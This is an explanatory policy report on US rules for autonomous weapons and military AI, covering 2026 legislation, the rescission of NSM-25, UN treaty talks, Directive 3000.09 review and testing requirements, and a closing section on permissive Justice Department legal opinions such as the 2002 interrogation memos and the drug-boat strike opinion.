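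Section 1647 would sort autonomous weapons and military AI into two tiers taken from the Coons-Reed bill. The bill calls these tiers levels of human judgment, but for weapons it defines them by the danger to human life if the weapon fails. The armed drone would clearly belong in the higher tier. The bill does not specify what more a human must do in the higher tier than in the lower one. For AI that is not a weapon, the higher tier depends on private data or on damage to the Pentagon's own mission, so a target-ranking program that endangers civilians would not automatically qualify.

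The committee adopted the same three prohibitions as Slotkin but dropped the waiver, and Just Security considers this version stronger. Its wording is stricter, but officials who cannot obtain an exception will have more reason to argue that their weapon already meets the standard, and they will dispute what "appropriate" means.

Section 1653 would require the defense secretary to issue regulations keeping the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. Humans would remain responsible for the use of any weapon, autonomous or not. This would make it harder to blame the machine after a bad strike, but would not by itself require the responsible person to check anything beforehand.

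Under Section 1524 of the House bill, which covers targeting software (Section 1513 in JED's summary), the updated directive would have to set requirements on subjects such as human responsibility, human intervention, testing and how systems are categorized. The Pentagon would decide how strict those requirements were and could later relax them.

The House passed its bill on July 22. On December 8, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text that drew on the House bill and the committee's June version. The House released a version the same day, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The Senate committee's announcement does not list the AI provisions kept in the negotiated text, so Sections 1647, 1653 and 1524 show what each side proposed, not necessarily what will become law. Both chambers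 still had to vote on a final text, and the president had to sign it.

Congress is promoting autonomy while it debates limits. The House text of December 8, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has separate sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on standards for autonomous defenses against small drones.

### How quickly a policy can change

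Supporters of a statute can cite the fate of National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued in October 2024 to guide the use of AI by defense and intelligence agencies. An accompanying framework listed forbidden uses, including removing humans from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in a single sentence. The safeguards had lasted about 19 months, and Congress had no vote on their removal.

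The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil-liberties group, disagrees. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* argues that the new memorandum promises respect for civil liberties but gives agencies little guidance on how to protect them.

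The instructions for weapons also give little detail. The White House ordered a new Directive 3000.09 that would ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Its instructions do not mention human judgment, the central requirement of the 2023 text. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update by the September deadline, or at all, and what a new version would contain. The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive, which could help the policy keep up with the technology but would also give officials a regular opportunity to weaken it. NSPM-11 creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

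Congress can write a Pentagon policy into law as it stood on a particular date, so that later changes to the policy do not change the law. Slotkin's bill requires other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow Directive 3000.09 as "dated January 25, 2023", so rewriting the directive would not loosen the law. Schiff's bill uses the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as they stood on January 1, 2025. Coons and Reed instead cite several Pentagon directives together with any "successor directive", which keeps the law current but lets the department alter what the law requires. However, by fixing the date, Slotkin's bill would also preserve the gaps in the 2023 directive until Congress amended the statute.

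### The UN proposal for a treaty

A national statute binds only one country, whose armed forces may resist limits that their enemies ignore. Since 2014, governments have discussed a common rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

Most proposals for a new treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. A more specific Red Cross proposal from 2021 would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and use near civilians. A human would also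 have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

The hypothetical drone attacks vehicles, so the Red Cross's ban on targeting people might not cover it, although the vehicles have crews. If the ban does not apply, the drone would have to meet the limits for regulated weapons. The square and the two-hour window are the right kind of limits, but farmers live in the square, and the drone has no link through which anyone could stop it.

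This approach would keep missile defenses legal while banning autonomous weapons that target people. But governments would have to agree on which weapons belong in which group, and each would have reason to call its own predictable.

In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to hold more talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty there. The expert group that agreed on a definition in 2026 was preparing for the convention's review conference that November. It is unclear whether the conference agreed to open treaty negotiations.

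Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A separate treaty could be stricter than anything the convention produces, but it might not bind the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons.

### The military case for flexibility

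The main arguments for flexible rules concern speed and jamming. A ship's crew cannot approve every shot at a volley of missiles, and a drone that must wait for an operator's consent is useless once the enemy jams its radio link. The White House adds in NSPM-11 that competitors are already using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. If only one side accepts strict limits, the other may gain an advantage.

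Flexibility could also protect civilians in some cases. The Coons-Reed exception for unmonitored weapons is based on the assumption that such a weapon may be safer than a supervised one. If that is true for a given weapon, a rule requiring constant monitoring could lead to more deaths.

The most careful human decision is sometimes made before the final approval. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), a Small Wars Journal commentary on the bipartisan House bill, argues that human judgment "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". A commander who chooses a small area, checks it for civilians and sets a short time limit may exercise more judgment than an operator who approves forty targets an hour.

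The advocacy group ARI takes the opposing view in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), arguing that an enemy can exploit autonomy by corrupting data or manipulating what the weapon detects. A targeting program trained in one environment can also give wrong results with high confidence in another, and operators cannot reliably spot these failures in real time. If an army removes the human operator to defeat jamming, its enemy may switch to deceiving the weapon's sensors.

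ARI also warns that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when people must keep up with machines in combat. This is a good reason to doubt that an abort button is a sufficient safeguard. It also counts against much of the proposed legislation, which relies on commanders and operators being able to intervene. If they rarely have time to do so, limits on where and when a weapon may operate will protect civilians better than a requirement that somebody watch it.

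Defensive weapons are less disputed, and most of the bills allow those that intercept incoming missiles. The harder cases are weapons like the drone, which search for targets in places where people live. Limits on area, time and target type address much of the military's concern because they still work when the radio link fails. They also let the commander make the decision when there is time to think. But they cannot keep the drone from firing if a bus stops beside the truck, so the case for flexibility is weakest where civilians may be present and nobody can call the weapon back.

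## Reviewing, testing and approving a system before use

A weapon that falls under the rules has to pass up to three checks before soldiers may use it. Lawyers determine whether anyone could use it lawfully, and testers find out what it does. For some autonomous weapons, senior officials must also approve development and, later, fielding. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) separates these processes, which people often group together as "review", and notes that they all rely on the same evidence. Poor test data therefore weakens both the legal opinion and the senior officials' decision.

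### The weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, applies when a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops, buys or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974.

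Reviewers usually ask four questions:

- Does a treaty that binds the state ban this kind of weapon outright, as with blinding lasers?
- Does the weapon cause injuries or suffering beyond what its military purpose requires?
- Can its users aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects?
- Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

The hardest question about autonomous weapons is usually whether users can aim them. A rifle passes easily because reviewers look at its normal use and leave each shot to the soldier's judgment, even though a soldier could murder someone with it. The hypothetical drone doesn't wait for a soldier to judge each strike. Whether its users can aim it at army trucks depends on how well its software distinguishes them from farmers' trucks in different weather and traffic. A lawyer needs test results to find that out, because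 the design documents can't show it.

A review may also find that the drone is lawful only under certain conditions. It might be lawful over empty farmland but not over a town. The review then protects people only if its conditions reach the commander who sets the drone's target area, for example as a limit in the mission-planning software.

Countries organize legal reviews of weapons differently. In the United States, the military service or agency that wants the weapon must arrange the legal review, and the Pentagon's General Counsel helps coordinate it for weapons that need senior review. In Britain, military lawyers at a defense ministry research center do the reviews. Sweden uses a committee that includes medical and technical experts as well as lawyers. This seems better suited to software, because a lawyer working alone may not know what to ask the engineers.

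More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but outside researchers have generally found regular review procedures in only about 20 or fewer. Other states may review weapons privately. The protocol does not require states to publish their findings, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a government has ever rejected a weapon. A state that buys a weapon abroad has the same duty to review it as a state that builds one, but may have little evidence beyond the seller's test data.

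### Software that learns, changes or only recommends

Unlike a rifle, software often changes after it passes review, and armies have good reasons to keep changing it. Wood and Hamilton explain that a model works better after retraining on recent data from the war it is used in. But small changes to the data or the training process can shift its behavior in important ways that are hard to trace. Testing a new version can also take longer than building the next one, so troops may be asking for a newer version before reviewers have finished examining the current one.

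Systems that keep learning during use are even harder to test. Lundgren and Wood think that almost certainly nobody could test such a weapon well enough to justify fielding it, because it may alter its own program after the tests end. The obvious remedy is to freeze the software before each deployment, retrain it at the base and check the new version before using it. An army that does this will adapt more slowly, but it will use the version that its testers checked.

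Directive 3000.09 may not cover programs that only recommend targets. But Article 36 applies to a "means or method of warfare" as well as a weapon, and a program that determines which buildings a planner looks at first is arguably a means of warfare. Just Security suggests that, besides technical accuracy, reviewers could examine whether such a program recognizes civilians and protected buildings, picks up patterns of civilian life, and presents its results in a way that helps operators see the risk.

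Reviewers could test the ranking program at the drone's headquarters by giving it a ten-day-old report about a village that the army has since left. They could see whether the program lowers the village's rank or displays the age of the report. They would then have to watch planners use the list under time pressure, because planners may not read a date in small print.

### Changes that should trigger a new review

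In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense lists five kinds of change that can send an approved autonomous weapon back to senior review. Applied to the drone, they might look like this:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Engineers retrain the image-matching software on new pictures |
| Missions | The army uses the drone to guard a road instead of searching a square |
| Environment | The unit moves from open farmland to a town |
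| Targets | The army adds pickup trucks to the stored images |
| Enemy countermeasures | The enemy starts hiding its trucks under farm tarpaulins |

This list is sensible, partly because the environment and the enemy can change without any change to the drone, and a rule triggered only by new software versions would miss that. Human Rights Watch adds that the list could address an old criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

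The weak point is the threshold for a new senior review, which is necessary only if the weapon differs "substantially" from the approved one and falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. Ten small updates can add up to a different weapon even if none of them was substantial. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the last one they approved, rather than the version just before it. They could also define the scope precisely at the start, by listing the permitted terrain and vehicle types and setting a minimum score on a fixed set of test images, so that anyone could see when the drone no longer met those terms.

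Smaller changes still receive some scrutiny. The directive requires legal reviews for modifications as well as new weapons, and testers must check that critical safety features still work after every software change. According to the Congressional Research Service, the system must also be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

### What the directive demands of testers

The testing rules apply to weapons whether or not they need senior review, including semi-autonomous ones. Engineers must verify that the hardware and software meet the specification and validate that they are fit for their intended use. In developmental tests, testers look for faults while the weapon is still being designed and built. In operational tests, they use it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

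The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The hypothetical drone has no way to get that input, so it would have to stop. Testers must also look for behavior that nobody designed, attack the software as a hacker would, and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it goes wrong.

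The service or agency that owns the weapon runs much of this work. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the developmental tests and evaluates the risk of failure. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads a separate Pentagon office, sets standards for operational tests. That office also approves the test plans of the programs it oversees, including the largest, and judges whether their weapons have met the standards. A cheap drone that the office doesn't oversee could reach the approval stage without anyone outside its own service having judged its operational tests.

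The directive gives these officials no maximum error rate to apply. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's goals, but does not specify what levels are acceptable. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no such thresholds.

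Human Rights Watch criticizes the phrase "sufficient confidence", which replaced a stronger duty to "ensure" that weapons were robust. The newer phrase is arguably more realistic, since no test can ensure that a weapon will never fail. Its weakness is that nobody has to decide, before seeing the test results, how much confidence is sufficient. Human Rights Watch also fears that a revised definition of "unintended engagement" could exclude harm to civilians who were not the target. This problem seems less serious, because the definition still includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows.

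The Senate bills of 2026 would fill only some of these gaps. Just Security points out that the Coons-Reed and Gillibrand bills require testing throughout a weapon's life but don't necessarily set benchmarks or specify who should evaluate the results. Slotkin's bill uses human error rates as a benchmark, but only for a waiver. Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence, which matters a great deal for the drone because tests with only army trucks wouldn't show how it responds to a farmer's truck.

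### What Maven's early accuracy figures measured

In early tests, Maven correctly identified 60% of tanks, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its score fell to 30% in snow. These are among the few public accuracy figures for an American targeting system, but Just Security reports them without giving the number of images or the method.

A system's average test score depends on the mix of conditions in the test. A program that recognizes 90% of tanks in clear weather but only 30% in snow would score 87% overall if 5% of the test images showed snow and the rest showed clear weather. If an army bought the program because of that score and then fought in snow, the program would miss most of the tanks.

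A 60% success rate at identifying tanks also doesn't show how often the program mistook a tractor for a tank, which is the mistake most likely to kill civilians. Failing to recognize a tank is a military problem. A useful test report has to give the rates of both mistakes, separately for each set of conditions in which troops will use the system.

### How many trials the drone needs

Suppose an army wants to show that a drone mistakes fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. Testers drive a civilian vehicle into the drone's view, record whether it tries to attack, and repeat the trial with a different vehicle.

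If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the drone would have a 99% chance of getting each trial right. Its chance of getting 300 independent trials right in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A drone that bad would therefore rarely produce a perfect run of 300, so after such a run the testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The general formula for the number of trials, *n*, needed to rule out an error rate of *p* is:

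*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

This gives 299 trials for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Dividing three by the error rate gives roughly the same numbers. These figures apply only if the drone makes no mistakes. If it makes one, the testers need about 473 trials to support the same claim about the 1% rate.

Reviewers can learn little from an error rate unless they multiply it by the number of civilians the weapon will encounter. Even a 1% error rate may be far too high. If a drone sees 200 farm vehicles on each flight, it will mistake two of them for army trucks on average. At 0.1%, it will make one such mistake every five flights.

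The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred pictures of one truck, taken on a single pass, are closer to one trial than to 300. And 300 perfect trials on a sunny test range in July don't show that the drone will work in snow, because they couldn't reveal the mistakes that snow causes.

Suppose the army plans to fly over farmland and villages, by day and by night, with and without snow. If the testers spread 300 trials evenly among these eight combinations, each gets fewer than 40, which is enough to rule out only error rates above about 8%. To support the 1% claim in every combination, they need about 2,400 trials. For 0.1%, they need about 24,000. They may have to repeat the trials each time the software is substantially retrained.

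Simulation can supply many of these trials cheaply, and the directive encourages automated testing wherever feasible. But testers still need enough real trials to know whether the drone behaves the same way with real trucks as with simulated ones. An enemy will also look for conditions that the testers left out, so a test result should come with a list of the conditions it covers, and the commander should treat anything outside that list as untested.

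### The two approvals in senior review

Autonomous weapons that aren't exempt need approval twice, each time from three officials who must all agree.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
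| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment | Demonstrations of the weapon, its training and its procedures confirm that they can |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions |
| Failures | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with a system for monitoring changes |
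| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The early approval is valuable because the design is still easy to change. If the officials doubt that a commander can control a drone with no radio link, they can ask for a link before the army has built a thousand drones without one. By the time the drones are fielded, adding a link could mean rebuilding the whole fleet.

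A working group advises the officials. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the operational test director and the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or on active duty. The group has most of the necessary expertise, but it has no outside members and no one from an office whose main job is protecting civilians.

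The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who sign approvals may request the waiver, so officials can ask to skip a check that they would otherwise carry out. The testing and legal duties set out elsewhere in the directive still apply, but under a waiver no senior official has to verify that anyone fulfilled them. The directive also sets no time limit on the waiver and does not require a review once the emergency is over.

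Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, under a provision of the 2026 NDAA summarized by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. This makes it harder for officials to use waivers routinely without Congress noticing. It does not stop the military from using the weapon during those 30 days, and the public may never see the notice.

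### What is known about reviews so far

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* suggests that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or officials had waived the review for any that did.

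The Pentagon has been much less open since. In January 2023, an official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through the process, saying he could not discuss individual systems. That August, a senior Pentagon expert said, "We have started that process", but added that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The article also reports that a spokesperson twice refused to discuss reviews of particular weapons and gave no explicit reason. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about the subject.

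At least one review had therefore probably begun by mid-2023. The public does not know how many weapons have entered the process since then, or whether officials have approved, rejected or changed any of them. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That claim, which might suggest that no weapon in use had needed the review, is hard to reconcile with the Phalanx gun, an automatic defense against missiles that the Pentagon's deputy secretary cited in 2023 as an example of autonomy in service for decades.

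According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must send the congressional defense committees an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The secretary must also tell the committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain it, so they should know whether the update that the White House ordered in June has been made.

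There are good reasons to keep a weapon's design and weaknesses secret, but they do not apply to the number of reviews, rejections and waivers each year. The Pentagon could publish those totals without naming any weapon, and outsiders could then at least see whether the process ever blocks a weapon.

### How review turns into a formality

Reviews often fail because they start too late. Wood and Hamilton warn that when a review starts only once a system is ready to deploy, any defect it finds forces costly changes to every version built on the faulty one. By then the army has spent the money, trained the crews and perhaps promised the weapon to a unit in combat, so a reviewer who finds a problem will be under pressure to call it acceptable.

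Reviewers may also depend on the people whose work they judge. The Pentagon memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (June 2026) gives one manager authority over smaller drones, uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and the software for autonomy and swarming, with exceptions for existing major programs. The manager directs the programs, sets their safety certification standards, oversees their operational testing and decides when they are ready for mass production. The memo tells the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount".

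This arrangement has some merit because it makes one person clearly responsible and lets the manager halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows. The deputy secretary gets quarterly briefings that include test results. The General Counsel supervises the manager's lawyers, so they have a boss outside the program. Staff on loan from other offices have less protection, because the manager may contribute to their performance evaluations. Any testers among them may have to criticize a program whose manager helps evaluate them.

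The memo keeps senior review but brings the reviewers closer to the programs. The manager reports to the deputy secretary, who also decides on waivers. A board that directs the manager includes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for acquisition and research, three of the four officials who sign approvals. These three may still judge a weapon fairly, but they will have helped steer its program.

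In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the operational test director cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He considered some of its work redundant. The remaining staff can still approve test plans, but they have less time to attend tests, examine raw data or argue with program officials about conditions missing from the tests. The cuts came as autonomous weapons were making testing more laborious.

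Auditors and legislators with access to the records can look for several warning signs:

- Reviewers have never rejected a weapon, sent one back or limited its use.
- The army signed the contract for mass production before the final test report or legal review.
- The pass mark appeared, or changed, after the results came in.
- The tests left out conditions that troops will obviously meet, such as snow or civilian traffic.
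- Software updates reached troops without a record of who judged them to be minor.
- One "urgent" waiver followed another for the same weapon.

None of these is proof. A record without rejections could mean that engineers abandon bad designs early because they expect a serious review. In that case, the records should include notes, canceled projects or design changes. If they contain only signatures, the review probably changed nothing.

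### Does review delay weapons that soldiers need?

The complaint about delay is serious because soldiers and civilians can die when the counter-drone weapons that would have protected them arrive late. In Ukraine, armies adapt drones and software within days, so a defense that arrives six months late may be useless against the drones then in the air. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months after it is adopted. In November 2026, Hegseth issued a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's "historically lengthy" approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

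It is less clear that senior review causes much of the delay. The Pentagon said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it, so it is very unlikely to have held any up before then, although the prospect of review may have discouraged some designs. The department has not disclosed whether senior review has delayed any weapons since. Many counter-drone weapons would be exempt anyway, because they defend bases against incoming machines. Ordinary purchasing rules may cause more of the delay. A clear review procedure can also be faster than a vague one, even if it has more steps, and some supporters of military autonomy welcomed the 2023 version of the directive. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Breaking Defense that under the old version it had not been clear whom to talk to or how to start a review.

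Wood and Hamilton argue that testing is a more likely bottleneck than paperwork, and that abolishing paperwork does not make testing faster. They add that many rules that seem unnecessary date from past accidents, some of them deadly. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. In a letter to Hegseth in June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that allies might then close their bases or airspace to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

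Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of the directive, is less worried about changes to it because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Soldiers do have good reason to reject a drone that crashes or attacks their own side, but they have less incentive to find out how often it attacks civilians, particularly if nobody returns to the area to count the dead. Testers therefore need to be assigned to look for that kind of error.

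The better way to reduce delay is to start reviews earlier and test faster. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, where they would advise on request while engineers are still designing the weapon. Review would then run alongside development, and fewer problems would surface at the end. Advisers might grow attached to a design they helped shape, so someone else should approve it. Because companies could decline the advice, the final review would have to remain as strict as before.

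The government can also pay for more testing capacity. The White House memorandum of June 2026 called for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days and for plans that include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Shared test images, simulators and ranges would let testers repeat thousands of trials on a new version of the drone's software in days.

Officials can also approve a system in stages as evidence accumulates. After 300 perfect trials over open farmland in daylight, they might let the army use the drone only in those conditions, and only where patrols have confirmed that few civilians remain. Use over villages, at night or in snow would each require separate trials. Troops would get the drone sooner than if they waited for all 2,400 trials, and the approval would not cover untested conditions.

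## How permissive legal opinions enable harm

Before soldiers use a weapon in a new way, a lawyer usually advises on whether it is legal. Most of this advice is ordinary and sound. A permissive legal opinion is official advice that an act is lawful, based on a reading of the law or the facts that independent lawyers would widely reject or doubt. Such an opinion lets a government do what a prohibition forbids while leaving the prohibition in place.

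The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department, is the most powerful source of legal advice inside the US government. The attorney general has delegated to it the job of telling the president and the agencies what the law allows. The executive branch treats its opinions as binding, and few of them come before a judge.

### How advice becomes permission

An opinion can turn a forbidden act into an approved one in six steps, although not every case includes them all:

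1. The people who want to act write the question and supply the facts. The lawyers seldom investigate for themselves.
2. The lawyers present a disputed reading of the law as settled.
3. The government keeps the opinion secret, so outside experts can't point out its mistakes.
4. The opinion binds the executive branch. An officer who thinks the act is illegal now has to contradict the Justice Department.
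5. Prosecutors leave alone the people who relied on the opinion.
6. Later lawyers cite the opinion as a precedent, sometimes for a bigger step.

Permissive legal opinions can enable harm even when everyone acts in good faith. Wendel points out in *Golden Shields* that no opposing lawyer attacks the weak arguments in private advice and no judge rules on them, as would happen in court, so a lawyer who gives such advice is in effect making law for the client.

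Sometimes a legal question leaves little doubt about how it will be answered. In August 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gave the White House a qualified yes on whether executive privilege can cover a president's conversations with private advisers. The White House had not named an adviser or a subject. Executive Functions' *OLC's Strange Opinion on Private Advisers* calls the answer "foreordained" and argues that OLC exaggerated the state of the law.

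### The "golden shield"

John Rizzo, a former general counsel of the CIA, called OLC's advice a "golden shield". Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who ran OLC in 2003 and 2004, explains the term in Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*. If OLC advises that a plan complies with criminal law, he writes, a later administration will almost certainly not prosecute the people who carried it out. He compares this to an advance pardon.

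No statute creates this protection. It rests partly on the Constitution, because the attorney general and OLC exercise the president's power to decide what the law means for the executive branch. It also rests on a defense called entrapment by estoppel, which prevents the government from telling people that an act is legal and then punishing them for it. Finally, attorneys general by custom avoid prosecuting people who relied on a previous administration's opinions, because officials would otherwise stop trusting OLC's advice, even when it is sound.

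Defendants who use the estoppel defense in the federal courts of the western states must show that an official with authority to give the advice knew all the relevant facts and told them the act was allowed. They must also show that they reasonably relied on the advice. Wendel argues that whether reliance is reasonable cannot depend on the quality of the legal argument, since nobody expects a helicopter pilot to find flaws in the Justice Department's legal reasoning. A weak opinion can therefore protect the pilot about as well as a strong one, unless the situation should have made the pilot ask more questions.

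The protection weakens if officials hid facts from the lawyers or if troops did things that the opinion did not cover, and it does not bind foreign or international courts. Goldsmith also doubts that the custom of restraint will survive President Trump's second term, although he expects Trump to issue pardons that would provide the same protection.

### The interrogation opinions of 2002

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA wanted to use brutal methods on a prisoner named Abu Zubaydah. Torture is a federal crime, so in July 2002 the agency asked the Justice Department to promise in advance not to prosecute its interrogators. The department's criminal division refused. On August 1, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) issued two opinions that gave the interrogators much the same protection. John Yoo wrote most of the text, and Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed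 the opinions.

In the first opinion, the lawyers concluded that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They adapted this wording from laws on medical benefits. They added that the torture ban might be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations ordered by a wartime president.

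The second opinion approved ten methods for use on Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning. It relied on the CIA's statements that Abu Zubaydah was one of al-Qaeda's top leaders and was hiding information about future attacks. The CIA later concluded that he had not been a member of al-Qaeda.

Interrogators waterboarded Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times that month. In 2014, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the CIA had held at least 119 prisoners in its secret program and had used the harsh methods on at least 39 of them.

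The first opinion leaked in June 2004, and Goldsmith, who by then led OLC, withdrew it. In December 2004, OLC published a replacement that dropped the organ-failure standard but stated in a footnote that its earlier conclusions about particular methods would not change. OLC approved waterboarding again in 2005. In January 2009, President Obama barred officials from relying on these opinions.

Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, had called for a "reckoning" before taking office, but he later announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within OLC's guidance. An investigation of interrogators who might have exceeded that guidance ended in 2012 without charges. The department's ethics office found that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled it and found that they had only shown poor judgment.

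Low-ranking guards at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had no such protection. The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* notes that military courts convicted them of abusing prisoners, while top officials faced no legal consequences.

### The killing of Anwar al-Awlaki

Anwar al-Awlaki was an American preacher living in Yemen. US officials said he had become a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there and had helped plan the failed bombing of an airliner in December 2009. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had to decide whether the government could lawfully kill him without a trial, despite a federal law against murdering Americans abroad.

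David Barron, the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded in July 2010 that the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki. Congress had authorized force against al-Qaeda in 2001, and in Barron's view a lawful killing in that war was not murder. He found no violation of al-Awlaki's constitutional rights because intelligence agencies had judged that al-Awlaki posed a "continued and imminent" threat and that capturing him was not feasible.

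In September 2011, a drone strike killed al-Awlaki and Samir Khan, another American. Two weeks later, a separate strike killed al-Awlaki's 16-year-old son, also an American. Officials said they had not specifically targeted Khan or the son. Courts dismissed the family's lawsuits. The public did not see the opinion until June 2014, after an appeals court ordered its release.

It is debatable whether this opinion counts as permissive. Barron stretched the word "imminent" to cover a man who might attack at some unknown time. But the opinion dealt with one named person, set conditions for killing him, and relied on a war that Congress had authorized.

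The Office of Legal Counsel's long 2010 opinion on killing Anwar al-Awlaki also shows the value of outside criticism. The New York Times reported in 2013 that the office's lawyers had written a shorter opinion earlier that year. They grew uneasy about it, partly after reading a legal blog about the law on killing Americans abroad, and then wrote the longer one. Outsiders could raise the problem because the press had already reported that the government wanted to kill al-Awlaki.

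### The strikes on suspected drug boats

On July 25, 2025, President Trump told the Pentagon to use force against foreign criminal groups the government had designated as terrorist organizations. On August 5, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring the military to positively identify anyone aboard. The first strike took place on September 2, and OLC issued its opinion on September 5, according to Judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026).

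OLC produced its written opinion after the military had killed people, though some accounts, including Wendel's, place the opinion before the first strike. OLC's lawyers may have given their view orally before writing it down, and the government describes the opinion as advice for the president's decision.

The opinion is still classified, so the public knows its reasoning only from people who have read it. According to The Intercept, OLC concluded that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Under the opinion's reasoning, the drugs are a lawful target because their sale pays for the cartels' side of the conflict, and the deaths of the people aboard are collateral damage. Trump gave the public a different reason, saying that each boat destroyed had been killing 25,000 Americans.

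Critics dispute nearly every part of this argument. Rebecca Ingber, a former State Department lawyer, told The Intercept that she had seen no evidence of an armed attack on the United States or of organized groups fighting it. Without an armed conflict, the people aboard are criminal suspects, and the Coast Guard used to arrest such suspects. Marty Lederman, who helped write the al-Awlaki opinion, also considers the strikes unlawful.

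The theory about drug money would be controversial even in a real war. Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* explains that most countries reject the American view that an army may attack property because its revenue sustains the enemy's war effort. When US forces bombed the Islamic State's oil tanker trucks, they first dropped leaflets urging the drivers to leave, because they still regarded the drivers as civilians.

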